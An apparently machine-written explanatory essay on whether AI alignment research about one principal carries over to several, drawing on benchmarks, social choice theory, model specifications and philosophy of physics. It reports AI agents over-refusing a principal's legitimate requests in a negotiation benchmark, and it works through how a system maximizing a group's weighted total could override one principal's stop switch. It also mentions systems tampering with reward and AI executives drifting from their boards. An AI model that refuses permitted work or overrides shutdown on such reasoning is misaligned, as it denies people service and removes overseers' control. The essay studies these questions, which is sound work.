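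In larger experiments, when two conflicting instructions shared a message, models followed the first in 72 to 95 percent of the replies that followed either. When the instructions came in separate messages, that share was only 23 to 63 percent. The order of Ana's and Ben's requests shouldn't matter if they ask for the same thing, but if they disagree, it can act as a weight that nobody chose. At most 3 percent of the replies that followed either instruction mentioned the conflict or hedged.

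| Comparison | Speakers | Conflict | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, one organizer | Fall to one | Same | Not controlled |
| Yang and colleagues, one user without conflict | Fall to one | None in either version | Falls |
| Cheng and colleagues | Rise from two to six | Rises | Rises |
| Kikuta | Always three | Rises | Rises |
| Zhang and colleagues | One message | Rises | Rises |
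| Laddha and colleagues, fixed length | One message | Rises | Same |

None of these comparisons goes from one speaker to two while holding both conflict and length fixed.

### One principal and a counterparty

Some of the same failures occur with only one principal. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) has 75 test items in which a model acts for a principal while talking to someone with different interests. In one item, the principal is asking $15,000 for a car and doesn't want the buyer to know they would accept $12,000. The model fails if it reveals the minimum or gives in to pressure. It also fails if it becomes so guarded that it refuses the seller's reasonable requests.

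On a core set of 36 items, nine of the 13 models failed in 5.5 to 19.5 percent of conversations. GLM-4.6 failed in 46 percent, GPT-5-mini in 54 percent, GPT-5 in 71 percent and Qwen3.5-27B in 75 percent. The three worst models leaked information in only 3 percent of conversations but refused something legitimate in 67 percent. The best nine leaked information in 12 percent and refused something legitimate in 14 percent.

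The test shows that a second party can cause trouble even when the model has only one person's wishes to serve. It doesn't compare one principal with two, because a buyer is not a principal. Part of the trouble is telling the principal apart from third parties. In a separate test, a prompt Li and Shi wrote to warn against adversarial strangers led the model to refuse the principal's own requests in 9 of 12 conversations. Labeling each message as coming from the principal or from a third party cut this to 3.

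Li and Shi did not test the same models on matched tasks without a counterparty. They acknowledge that the three worst models may refuse so often because of the counterparty or because they are more cautious in general.

### Training or structure?

Yang and colleagues call the move to several principals a qualitative shift, but a lower score with several users may only reflect how the models were trained. They point out that training conversations usually have one user role and that RLHF usually fits a single reward. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of earlier studies, describes how an assistant designed for one person may attribute one user's history to another, or merge the beliefs of several users, when people share it.

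Learned habits affect the results. In another control, Yang and colleagues gave the most authority to the person with the most junior job title and told the models that authority did not follow titles. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 7 points, while the other three models' scores did not fall. Claude had apparently learned to defer to senior titles, a habit that serving several people does not require.

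In *MP-Bench* (2026), voice agents played simple word and number games. They handled turn-taking far better with one human than with several, where they were close to chance at judging when to speak. This apparently abrupt change came from difficulty in working out who had spoken, rather than in taking turns within a group. In a control test, text models that read the group conversations were also at chance without speaker labels, at 49 percent, but reached 98 percent with correct labels.

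In general, researchers would need to know the best result any system could achieve before they could separate the effects of training from those of structure. In the office, the best compromise is 22 degrees, which leaves Ana and Ben with a total discomfort of 8, measured by squared distance. A model that picks 23 produces a total of 10. No training could remove the first 8, so that part is structural, and the other 2 is the model's error. If Ben instead wants 20 + d degrees, the structural part is d²/2, which shrinks smoothly to zero as d does. We don't know whether the model's error would also shrink.

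Researchers could find out by training two copies of one base model on the same tasks, with equal amounts of data. One copy would see only single-user conversations, and the other would also see conversations with several labeled users. Both would then take a test that separately varies the number of speakers, from one to six, and the degree of conflict, with every conversation padded to the same length. In the one-speaker version, an organizer would state everyone's wishes so that the model had the same information. The organizer control already covers part of this design, but Yang and colleagues tested existing models and did not train any.

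If only the copy trained on single users made larger errors when a second speaker joined, its training would be the cause. If both copies did, the cause would probably be more fundamental, although more of the training given to the other copy might still remove it.

The experiments would also have to distinguish a jump from an ordinary decline. If a model gets each person's wishes right 90 percent of the time, independently, it gets everything right 90 percent of the time for one person, 81 percent for two and 73 percent for three. If it instead scored 99 percent for one person and the same 81 and 73 percent for two and three, adding the second person would have caused an extra drop that adding the third did not.

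## Does the case of exactly one principal ever occur?

So far, one principal has meant Ana alone in the office, wanting 20°C. But Ana may be divided about what she wants, and an assistant that only she talks to usually also answers to the company that built it. If every real system has some conflict within or among its principals, then the case of exactly one principal never occurs and is only an idealization, like a fluid without friction. That would matter most where the limit is singular, because even a very small conflict would then make a real system behave differently from one with exactly one principal.

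### A cycle inside one person

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that many people's preferences don't fit any utility function, even approximately. The evidence included an informal experiment in which 62 college students chose between imaginary marriage candidates. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe the experiment in detail in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*

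| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| B | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| C | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

A beats B on intelligence and wealth, B beats C on intelligence and looks, and C beats A on looks and wealth. Someone who always prefers the candidate who is better on more criteria will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox with three criteria in place of three voters.

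Seventeen of the 62 students had cyclic preferences, close to the 15 or so expected if every student had tossed a coin for each pair. But coin tosses would produce cycles in both directions, and all 17 students preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. If both directions were equally likely, the chance of all 17 cycles running the same way would be about 1 in 65,000. May took this as evidence that these students were counting criteria. The other 45 ranked the candidates consistently, 21 of them from most to least intelligent.

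A cycle lets whoever orders the choices determine the result. Suppose Ana has the same cycle over three laptops, A, B and C, and an assistant shows her two at a time and drops the one she rejects. If it starts with A and B, she ends up with C. If it starts with B and C, she ends up with A, and if it starts with A and C, she ends up with B. She could also lose money. If she owns B and will pay a dollar for each improvement, she will swap it for A, then for C, then for B again, and be three dollars poorer.

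Requiring a larger majority of criteria makes cycles longer but doesn't rule them out. Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out that an option that is better on 11 of 12 equally important criteria seems clearly better overall, yet this rule can produce a cycle with just 12 options.

Another rule they discuss, which the psychologist Amos Tversky studied in 1969, is close to a strict order of priority. An employer prefers the more intelligent applicant but treats a gap of less than three IQ points as a tie and then prefers the more experienced one. Suppose three applicants have IQs of 115, 117 and 119, and 7, 3 and 0 years of experience. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third because of experience, but the third to the first because of intelligence. Such a cycle is possible with any positive tolerance for gaps in IQ but not with zero tolerance, so the possibility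 of a cycle has a singular limit. The IQs in a cycle of three must all lie within twice the tolerance, so their range shrinks smoothly to zero as the tolerance does.

Researchers disagree about how common these cycles are. *Transitive mate preferences* (Wang, He and He, 2021) found that individuals rarely showed cycles when choosing repeatedly between pairs of potential partners. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) used lotteries designed to bring out cycles and found that cycles could be the most common pattern.

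Bar-Hillel and Margalit use an example from C. R. Blyth to show how lotteries can lead to circular preferences. One lottery pays 3 for certain. A second pays 2 with probability 0.6 and 5 otherwise, and a third pays 1 with probability 0.4 and 4 otherwise. The first probably pays more than the second, the second than the third, and the third than the first. People who prefer whichever lottery will probably pay more therefore have circular preferences. Comparing average payments (3, 3.2 and 2.8) avoids this.

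Even a person whose preferences contain no cycles may not have one fixed ranking for a system to learn. People often choose one gamble over another and then put a higher cash value on the one they rejected. An assistant that learned from Ana's choices could disagree with one that learned from her prices, although both had observed her accurately. Bar-Hillel and Margalit suspect that rules of thumb may conceal consistent preferences. They concede that this is hard to establish, since they have no way to find out what someone prefers except from what that person chooses.

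### Criteria in place of voters

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, May reinterpreted Arrow's theorem as a reason to expect cycles in a person's preferences whenever their criteria conflict. Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause also applied the theorem to a single decision-taker, in a 1986 chapter named after Goethe's Faust, who complains of two souls in one breast. Vienneau (2010) explains in *Faustian Agents* that if a person ranks outcomes along several dimensions with no common scale, Arrow's theorem implies that there is in general no single overall ranking. Krause later called a person's method of choosing from such rankings their "character". An assistant would then have to learn Ana's character as well as her criteria, because two people with the same criteria can choose differently.

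The analogy between criteria and voters has limits. Susan Hurley objected in 1985 that a voter could rank the same options in many ways, but a moral criterion can rank them in only one. A method for weighing moral reasons therefore doesn't have to meet the requirement in Arrow's theorem that it work for every combination of rankings.

This objection is less decisive for an assistant that does all of Ana's shopping. The products change from day to day, so their rankings by price, quality and speed will occur in many combinations. However, Arrow's independence condition concerns different rankings of the same products. A similar impossibility result for different products requires assuming that Ana treats any two pairs of products alike if the same criteria favor the same side. She can reasonably treat the pairs differently, because saving $500 may outweigh better quality when saving $5 does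 not.

She can also let one criterion dictate. *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem* (Gaertner, 2018) reviews a debate about whether the theorem applies to a single engineer who compares designs on several criteria. Unlike voters, who normally count equally, criteria usually differ in weight. Some participants reject dictatorship by one criterion as irrational, while the philosopher Marcel Weber accepts it in the choice between scientific theories. Whoever is right, the 21 students who ranked candidates by intelligence overruled no other person. Giving up Arrow's ban on dictatorship is therefore much less serious within one person than between two.

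### A game between parts of a person

Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, questioned the common view that the theory of individual choice is easier than that of collective choice. As Musialik and Musialik (2019) explain in *Multiple Utility Concepts*, the conventional theory weights a person's values and adds them up, whereas Kavka proposed that some choices result from a game between "subagents", each of which pursues one value. The outcome then depends on the rules of the game as well as on the values, and it can be bad for every subagent, as in one of Kavka's examples, an internal prisoner's dilemma.

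Suppose Ana cares about her career and her leisure. She plans her weekdays with only her career in mind and her weekends with only her leisure in mind. In the table, the first number measures how well the week serves her career, and the second how well it serves her leisure.

| | Weekends include some work | Weekends are all leisure |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays include some leisure | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Weekdays are all work | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

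Working all through the weekdays is better for her career whatever she does at weekends, and keeping her weekends free is better for her leisure whatever she does on weekdays. If she does both, her career and her leisure each get 2, although a more balanced week would give each of them 3.

Musialik and Musialik like that the two values need no common scale. The argument compares 4 with 3 and 2 with 1 within each value, and never compares a unit of career with a unit of leisure. If Ana weighted the values, she would put them on one scale and have a single utility function again. But Musialik and Musialik object that a theory of choice can't rest on payoff tables that someone has simply assumed.

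A more basic difficulty is that the players in a prisoner's dilemma choose separately, but a career doesn't choose anything, and Ana can look at the whole table and plan a balanced week. The game is realistic only if something prevents her from deciding about the whole week at once.

### Ana on Sunday and Ana on Monday

Time can prevent there from being exactly one principal, because Ana can't make Monday's decisions on Sunday unless she can bind herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes the general problem that each choice in a series can seem to serve a person's concerns well even though the series as a whole does not.

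A single person whose impatience isn't constant can abandon a plan to wait, as Jackson and Yariv's couple did. Suppose Ana divides the value of any reward by one plus the number of days until she gets it, a simple version of a curve that some psychologists use to describe impulsive choices. To her, 10 units today are worth 10 and 15 units tomorrow are worth 7.5, so she takes the 10. If both rewards are two days further off, they are worth about 3.3 and 3.8, so she plans to wait for the 15. Two days later she faces the original choice and takes the 10.

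Suppose Ana, her assistant's only user, tells it on Sunday to block news sites every morning, then tells it at nine on Monday to unblock them. Knowing exactly what she wants on each day doesn't determine how much Sunday's wish should count on Monday, so the assistant needs something like a weight for each wish.

Misreporting can return too. On Sunday, Ana might tell the assistant that a report due on Friday is due on Thursday, so that it will start reminding her earlier. She would be deceiving it to overrule herself later in the week. She could also tell it to refuse any request to unblock the sites before noon, which would give her earlier self a veto. Without the assistant, she might have had to ask a colleague to choose a password and keep it from her.

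### What one person can settle

These maneuvers take planning, and Ana will usually remember them on Monday. At any single moment, she has several advantages over Ana and Ben.

Ana has one body and one budget. When she and Ben divided 100 units, he could refuse to agree and leave with 30. If Ana can't decide where to eat, she may miss lunch, but no part of her has a veto like Ben's, because no part can leave and eat somewhere else.

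Ana also has the authority to settle the matter. Bar-Hillel and Margalit note that people are more willing to trade off criteria once they realize they are in a cycle and want to escape it. Ana can decide that $100 is worth an hour of her time, and an assistant can then use that rate. Nobody has the same authority to decide how much of Ana's discomfort is worth an hour of Ben's.

Finally, Ana reports on all her criteria herself. If she tells an assistant that looks matter more to her than they do, she gets a worse result by her own standards. Weighting problems and cycles can therefore still arise within one person, but strategic reports, vetoes and secrets mostly don't, except between earlier and later selves. One person is a good approximation to one principal if the designer is worried about misreporting. If the designer needs a single consistent ranking, it depends on the person and the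 choice.

### Who else is in an ordinary chat?

Even if Ana knew exactly what she wanted, a commercial assistant would not answer only to her. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, ranks instructions in a "chain of command". In the version from late 2025, OpenAI sets the top two levels, which are root rules that nobody else can override and then system-level rules. Below them come instructions from developers, who build products on the model, then instructions from users, and finally default guidelines. If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. If they have the same rank, the later one normally replaces the earlier one.

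Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators (the businesses that deploy the model) and users. Claude gives them trust in that order, though the order isn't strict. An operator may limit what Claude does for users without giving a reason, as long as a legitimate business could plausibly have one, but it may not turn Claude against users' basic interests. For example, Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere.

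A shop might tell its chatbot to discuss only the shop's products. If Ana asks for a competitor's prices, the chatbot should follow the shop's instruction under either document. But she can still ask about any of the shop's products, in any order or language.

Ana therefore has far more influence than her low rank suggests. When Ben came strictly second, his wishes rarely mattered, because exact ties were rare. But instructions create ties all the time. Thousands of answers obey the shop's instruction equally well, and the choice among them depends on Ana's wishes.

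The protections in Anthropic's constitution are more like Ben's guaranteed 30 units. They don't shrink as an operator adds restrictions, so the user keeps them even when the operator decides almost everything else.

OpenAI's rule for instructions of equal rank is that the later one wins. This makes sense for one person who changes their mind, but if Ana and Ben share an account, it favors whichever of them typed last. Even if Ana is the only user, a literal reading of the rule would favor her request on Monday to unblock the news sites over her request on Sunday to block them. The rule thus settles a conflict between two people, or between one person's earlier and later selves, that the system may not have detected.

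### Principals as one axis among three

LaCroix defines the three axes of misalignment by what goes wrong on each:

- **Objectives:** the goal in the program is a poor substitute for what people want.
- **Information:** people can't observe or verify what the system is doing.
- **Principals:** the people involved have different or conflicting interests.

A system could have a perfect objective and hide nothing, yet still serve one group at another's expense. Having only one principal also doesn't prevent a system from having a flawed objective or hiding something.

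LaCroix's main example, predictive policing, involves all three. Police departments want to reduce crime, but the software learns from arrest records, which are a better record of where officers have been than of where crimes occur. It sends more officers to heavily policed areas, they make more arrests there, and the new records make those areas look even more dangerous. The residents are the most affected and have the least opportunity to correct the model.

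LaCroix counts developers, companies, regulators and users as principals, along with anyone else a system affects. By that definition, a system can have exactly one principal only if it affects nobody else, which is true of hardly any system. A narrower definition could count only those the system is meant to serve, but a commercial chatbot would still have at least two principals, the company and a user.

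People who disagree about values may still accept a published ranking if they think the procedure is fair. LaCroix accepts that fair procedures can reduce conflict on the principals axis, but argues that they don't correct a bad objective or reveal hidden information. People also differ in power and expertise, so they are unlikely to have equal influence over the procedure.

### One principal, one request at a time

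A commercial chat never reaches the one-principal case by letting the other principals' weights fall to zero, because the company gives its own rules top priority. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer comes closer, since there is no operator and the developer can't intervene in the conversation. But the developer's earlier decisions and the pooled choices of its raters still shape the answers.

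In chats, the case of one principal arises much more often by the route where wishes converge. If Ana asks for the typing errors in an email, she, the operator and the developer normally all want her to get a correct list, so their ranking makes no difference. Ana's own wishes converge in the same way when one laptop is better than the others on every criterion. In such cases the system can treat its several principals as one without error. That can change with her next message, for example if she asks the shop's chatbot whether the laptop is cheaper elsewhere.

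## Does research on one principal carry over to several?

Some quantities change smoothly as several principals become one, and others jump. Philosophers of physics have long argued over what such jumps show about how a simpler theory relates to the fuller one that replaced it. Their arguments help a designer tell which results about one principal still hold for several.

### What a singular limit shows

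Batterman (2004), in *Response to Belot's "Whose Devil?"*, defends the view that a fundamental theory sometimes can't explain a phenomenon without help from the older theory it replaced. The rainbow is one example. In ray optics, raindrops bend sunlight so that rays bunch together along certain curves, where the theory predicts infinite brightness. Wave optics predicts a finite brightness, with faint fringes beside the main bow. As Hooker explains the argument, one can't describe the fringes without referring to the curves where rays bunch together, although the wave theory contains no rays.

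Belot (2003), in *Whose Devil?*, objected that one can define the mathematics of rays within the mathematics of waves, so only the waves need a physical interpretation. Hooker also doubts that needing a word proves much, since someone who explains a reported flying saucer as an odd cloud still needs the words "flying saucer".

Wayne (2010), in *Emergence and Singular Limits*, argues that the underlying theory can give a full explanation even when the limit is singular. The example is an oscillator named after the engineer Balthasar van der Pol, with the equation

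x″ − ε(1 − x²)x′ + x = 0.

Here x is the oscillator's position, x′ its velocity and x″ its acceleration. At ε = 0 it behaves like a frictionless spring and keeps its initial swing size. At positive ε, the middle term adds energy when x is between −1 and 1 and removes energy outside that range. For small ε, a swing of size a gains about επa²(1 − a²/4) in energy per cycle. The gain is positive when a is below 2 and negative when a is above 2, so every swing ends up at about size 2. The table shows a swing that starts at size 1.

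| Cycles | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.24 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.99 | 1.24 | 1.02 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 1.99 | 1.24 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.99 | 1 |

The long-run size of the swings is 2 for every small positive ε but 1 at ε = 0, so the limit is singular. The energy balance explains both values. Batterman's supporters could object that the energy balance assumes each swing has the same shape as a frictionless spring's. But a computer can solve the full equation step by step without this assumption and get nearly the same sizes.

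Butterfield agrees that a singular limit isn't enough to make behavior new relative to the underlying theory, and adds that new behavior can also appear when the limit is regular. When new behavior appears at a limit, a weaker form of it usually appears before the limit is reached. In *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions* (2011), Butterfield and Bouatta apply this to changes such as boiling. Under widely applicable assumptions, statistical mechanics gives a perfectly abrupt change only for infinitely many particles, but the water in a kettle boils with finitely many.

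In a toy model, N sites are either all full or all empty, and the odds that they are full are z^N to 1. At z = 1 the odds are even. At z = 1.01, the probability that they are full is 52 percent for ten sites, 73 percent for a hundred and 99.995 percent for a thousand. The probability changes continuously around z = 1 for any finite N, but with a thousand sites the change is nearly a jump. Butterfield and Bouatta consider this near-jump physically real, but not the infinite system.

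These philosophers ask whether we still need the simpler theory once we have the fuller one. Alignment researchers have the opposite problem, because they have mostly studied the simpler case and want to know how much of what they learned carries over to the fuller one. Lens design is a better guide to that question. Designers trace rays to find where an image will form, even though ray optics is a singular limit of wave optics. But ray optics wrongly predicts that a perfect lens will focus a star to a point. The light spreads over a disk whose width is about 2.44 times the wavelength times the lens's f-number, or about a hundredth of a millimeter for green light at f/8.

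A designer who used only rays would put the sensor in the right place but expect too sharp a picture. The prediction of infinite brightness at the focus shows that the theory needs correcting there. A jump at one principal can similarly show where a theory needs correcting.

### Starting with one person

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch sorts research by the simplest social setting it applies to. "Single/single" work concerns one human and one AI system, while "multi/single" work concerns several humans and one system. Critch calls studying single/single interactions "a good first step" toward understanding the more complicated settings.

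The case for starting with one principal is that many hard problems don't depend on whose wishes the system serves. A system that learns to tamper with its own reward signal instead of doing its task will fail Ana alone in much the same way as it fails Ana and Ben. Combining people's wishes is then a separate step, which does nothing when there is only one person because the combined wish is hers.

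Some researchers expect that people could also skip this step by giving each person an AI delegate. The delegates could use existing institutions, such as contracts, markets and votes. Each delegate would keep track of only one person's wishes, which should avoid some of the confusion that language models show with several users.

But delegates still have to settle the conflict. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a delegate who serves them perfectly, and the heating stays at 17 degrees if the delegates can't agree. If discomfort is measured by squared distance, Nash's bargaining solution is about 20.7 degrees, with a total discomfort of 11.3, while a setting of 22 would reduce the total to 8. At either setting, any change that helps one person hurts the other, so serving each person perfectly doesn't determine the temperature.

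The range of possible agreements shrinks to nothing as Ben's preferred temperature approaches Ana's. So when people nearly agree, solving the one-person problem and leaving the rest to delegates gets close to the best result.

### A difference in kind

Other researchers, including Yang and colleagues, think that adding people changes the problem itself. Critch and Krueger's 2020 report on existential safety outlines 29 research directions and divides them by the number of human stakeholders and AI systems, according to *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*.

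In the later post, Critch argues that progress in alignment, which usually concerns one stakeholder and one system, is "inadequate for ensuring existential safety", meaning protection from AI risks as grave as human extinction. Critch also scores research areas out of 10 for how much they help with such safety, but calls the scores entirely subjective.

| Research area | Simplest setting | Score |
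|---|---|---|
| Learning preferences | One human, one AI | 1 |
| Minimizing side effects | One human, one AI | 4 |
| Human–robot interaction | One human, one AI | 6 |
| Interpretability | One human, one AI | 8 |
| Fairness | Several humans, one AI | 6 |
| Computational social choice | Several humans, one AI | 7 |
| Accountability | Several humans, several AIs | 8 |

Interpretability, the study of how AI systems work inside, ties for the highest score even though it applies with a single human, so the scores depend on more than the number of people. They also reflect a judgment about politics. Critch expects governments and the public to demand fair and accountable AI, and thinks such demands are hard to enforce until researchers have shown that companies can meet them. That is a reason to study groups early, but it doesn't show that results about one person fail for two.

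Critch also warns that small errors accumulate. Being 55 percent sure that a million operations will all avoid a catastrophe requires being about 99.99994 percent sure of each. At 99.9999 percent, the chance that all go well is only about 37 percent, if the operations are independent. The calculation is right, but it depends on the number of operations, not the number of principals. A system that performed a million operations for Ana alone would have to be just as reliable.

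Competition between systems is harder to reduce to the one-person case. Suppose several companies each have an AI chief executive that reports to a human board. If an executive keeps its board happy while drifting away from what the board wants, some alignment researchers would call this an ordinary failure to serve one principal. But each board may also knowingly accept less oversight because its competitors have, even if all the boards would prefer a joint agreement to keep checking. Better alignment would make oversight easier, but it wouldn't by itself produce that agreement. This is a limit of aligning one system with one principal, but it doesn't settle how a single system should serve Ana and Ben.

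### Whether to serve a group at all

A more radical objection is that designers shouldn't try to serve a group as such. *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* argues that if people aren't aligned with each other, it will be very hard to align any AI system with "humans in general". Some critics go further and say that a group has no wishes for the system to discover until someone chooses a procedure for combining its members' wishes. People also disagree about which procedure to use, and the designers can't leave that choice to the system, because it would need a procedure for choosing.

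A procedure that sounds fair can reward malice. Suppose Ana and Ben are bargaining over 100 hours of computing time. If they can't agree, a coin toss decides who controls the whole system. If both care only about their own hours, each expects 50 hours on average from the toss, so they split the time equally.

Now suppose Ben would also enjoy deleting Ana's files. Deleting them is worth one hour to him and is as bad for her as losing 200 hours. Ana now expects −50 hours from the toss (half of 100 plus half of −200), while Ben expects 50.5. Nash's solution gives Ben all 100 hours, and Ana accepts because getting no hours is better for her than the toss.

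Ben still gets all of the time if deleting the files is worth only a thousandth of an hour to him. If it is worth nothing, he has no reason to delete them, and the equal split can return. The outcome therefore has a singular limit as his malice disappears. Giving Ben a smaller chance of winning control may not protect Ana. With a 1 in 100 chance, he gets all of the time if she would lose 20,000 hours from the deletion.

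This is a strong argument against that procedure but a weaker one against serving groups in general. If the rules prevent the winner of the toss from deleting the other person's files, the split is equal again. A designer who had studied Ana alone would have had no reason to think of this rule, because no other principal could have threatened her.

### Pursuing a given objective

Much alignment research takes an objective as given and asks how to make a system pursue it reliably. This research carries over most directly, because a group's weighted total is also an objective. In the office, where t is the temperature and w is Ben's share of the weight, the total discomfort is

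(1 − w)(t − 20)² + w(t − 24)² = (t − 20 − 4w)² + 16w(1 − w).

The last term doesn't depend on the temperature, so serving Ana and Ben is exactly the same control problem as serving one person who wants 20 + 4w degrees. If Ana and Ben have different beliefs, the mixture lemma still turns their problem into a single decision problem, though a more complicated one.

However, an accuracy that is good enough for Ana may not be good enough for Ben. Suppose Ben's weight w is 0.001, and lowering the blind is worth 5 to him and nothing to Ana. Leaving it up reduces the weighted total by only 0.005, so a system that always gets within 0.01 of the best total might never lower it. In general, if the total falls short by η and Ana is unaffected, Ben can lose as much as η/w. To protect him, the permitted error has to shrink in proportion to his weight.

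Developers can detect this failure only if they measure what each principal gets, not just the total. Tests with one principal don't need this separate measurement.

### Inferring wishes from behavior

Methods for learning one person's wishes carry over to several people if the system knows who did what and people act honestly, because it can then apply the method to each person separately. Suppose instead that it sees only a thermostat's history, without names, and averages the chosen temperatures. If Ana is the only user and always chooses 20, the average is 20 however often she adjusts the dial. If Ben also uses it, always chooses 24, and adjusts it three times as often as she does, the average is 23, though equal weights would give 22. The average weights people by how often they adjust the dial, even though no one intended that.

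This error shrinks with the disagreement. If Ben wants 20.1 degrees, the average is 20.075 and the equal-weight setting is 20.05. Recording names removes the error, but a longer anonymous history would not. In other cases, such as anonymous comparisons of answers, even unlimited data may not be enough to tell which option is better for the group.

Names aren't enough if Ben exaggerates, knowing how the system uses the record. As with the office lights, giving him less weight may not make him more honest, so the designer needs something like the median rule. The designer still has to choose the weights.

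### Accepting correction

An AI system accepts correction if it lets its principals stop it or change what it is doing. With one principal, uncertainty about what an action is worth to her can give the system a reason to accept correction. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 to Ana, the principal, and only she knows which. If the system acts without asking, she gets 0 on average. If she can stop it, she gets 1 half of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.5. A system whose goal is to serve her should therefore let her stop it.

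Suppose Ben is also in the office and the action is worth V to him, but only Ana holds the switch and she considers only herself. The expected total is wV if the system ignores the switch and ½[(1 − w) + wV] if it obeys, so this argument for obeying holds only if V is less than (1 − w)/w.

With equal weights, a system that maximizes the weighted total has a reason to override Ana whenever the action matters more to Ben than to her. If Ben's weight is 0.01 and Ana's is 0.99, it has such a reason only if Ben's stake is more than 99 times hers. The one-person argument therefore returns smoothly as Ben's weight falls to zero, provided his stake is limited. A developer who wants Ana's switch to work in every case can't rely on this argument and has to separately require the system to obey the switch.

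The developer also has to decide who can stop the system. Suppose each principal independently notices a dangerous fault 90 percent of the time and tries to stop a healthy system 10 percent of the time.

| Principals | Faults stopped if anyone can stop it | False stops if anyone can stop it | Faults stopped if all must agree | False stops if all must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
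| 2 | 99% | 19% | 81% | 1% |
| 5 | 99.999% | 41% | 59% | 0.001% |

With one principal the two rules are identical, so research on that case gives no reason to prefer either. If a missed fault could be disastrous and a pause would do little harm, letting anyone stop the system is probably better. But a pause may hurt one principal more than another. If switching off the heating leaves the office at 17 degrees, Ben suffers more than Ana, and she can use the switch as a threat. One compromise would let either of them pause the system briefly but require both to agree before it changes its objective.

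### Deciding whose instruction counts

Research on one principal helps least with authority. It can show how to train a system to tell its principal from a stranger, which is still necessary with two principals, but it doesn't cover how to divide authority between them.

Suppose Ana controls the travel budget and Ben controls the schedule. Ana tells an assistant to book the cheapest flight, and Ben tells it to book one that arrives by nine. If the cheapest flight lands at eight, the assistant can obey both. If the only flight that arrives by nine costs $400 more, the assistant needs to know whether the choice is a question about the budget or the schedule. An extra cost of $1 raises the same question, but a wrong answer then does little harm. The assistant could reasonably settle small conflicts by itself and ask about large ones.

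Permission to see information matters just as much when people's wishes converge. If Ana may read a file of salaries and Ben may not, showing it to him is a breach even if they both want the same things from the assistant. The breach is just as serious if the assistant gives Ben's wishes a weight of only 0.001. An assistant that serves only Ana may have to keep her secrets from outsiders, but never from another principal, so developers need at least two principals to test whether an assistant can keep one principal's secrets from another.
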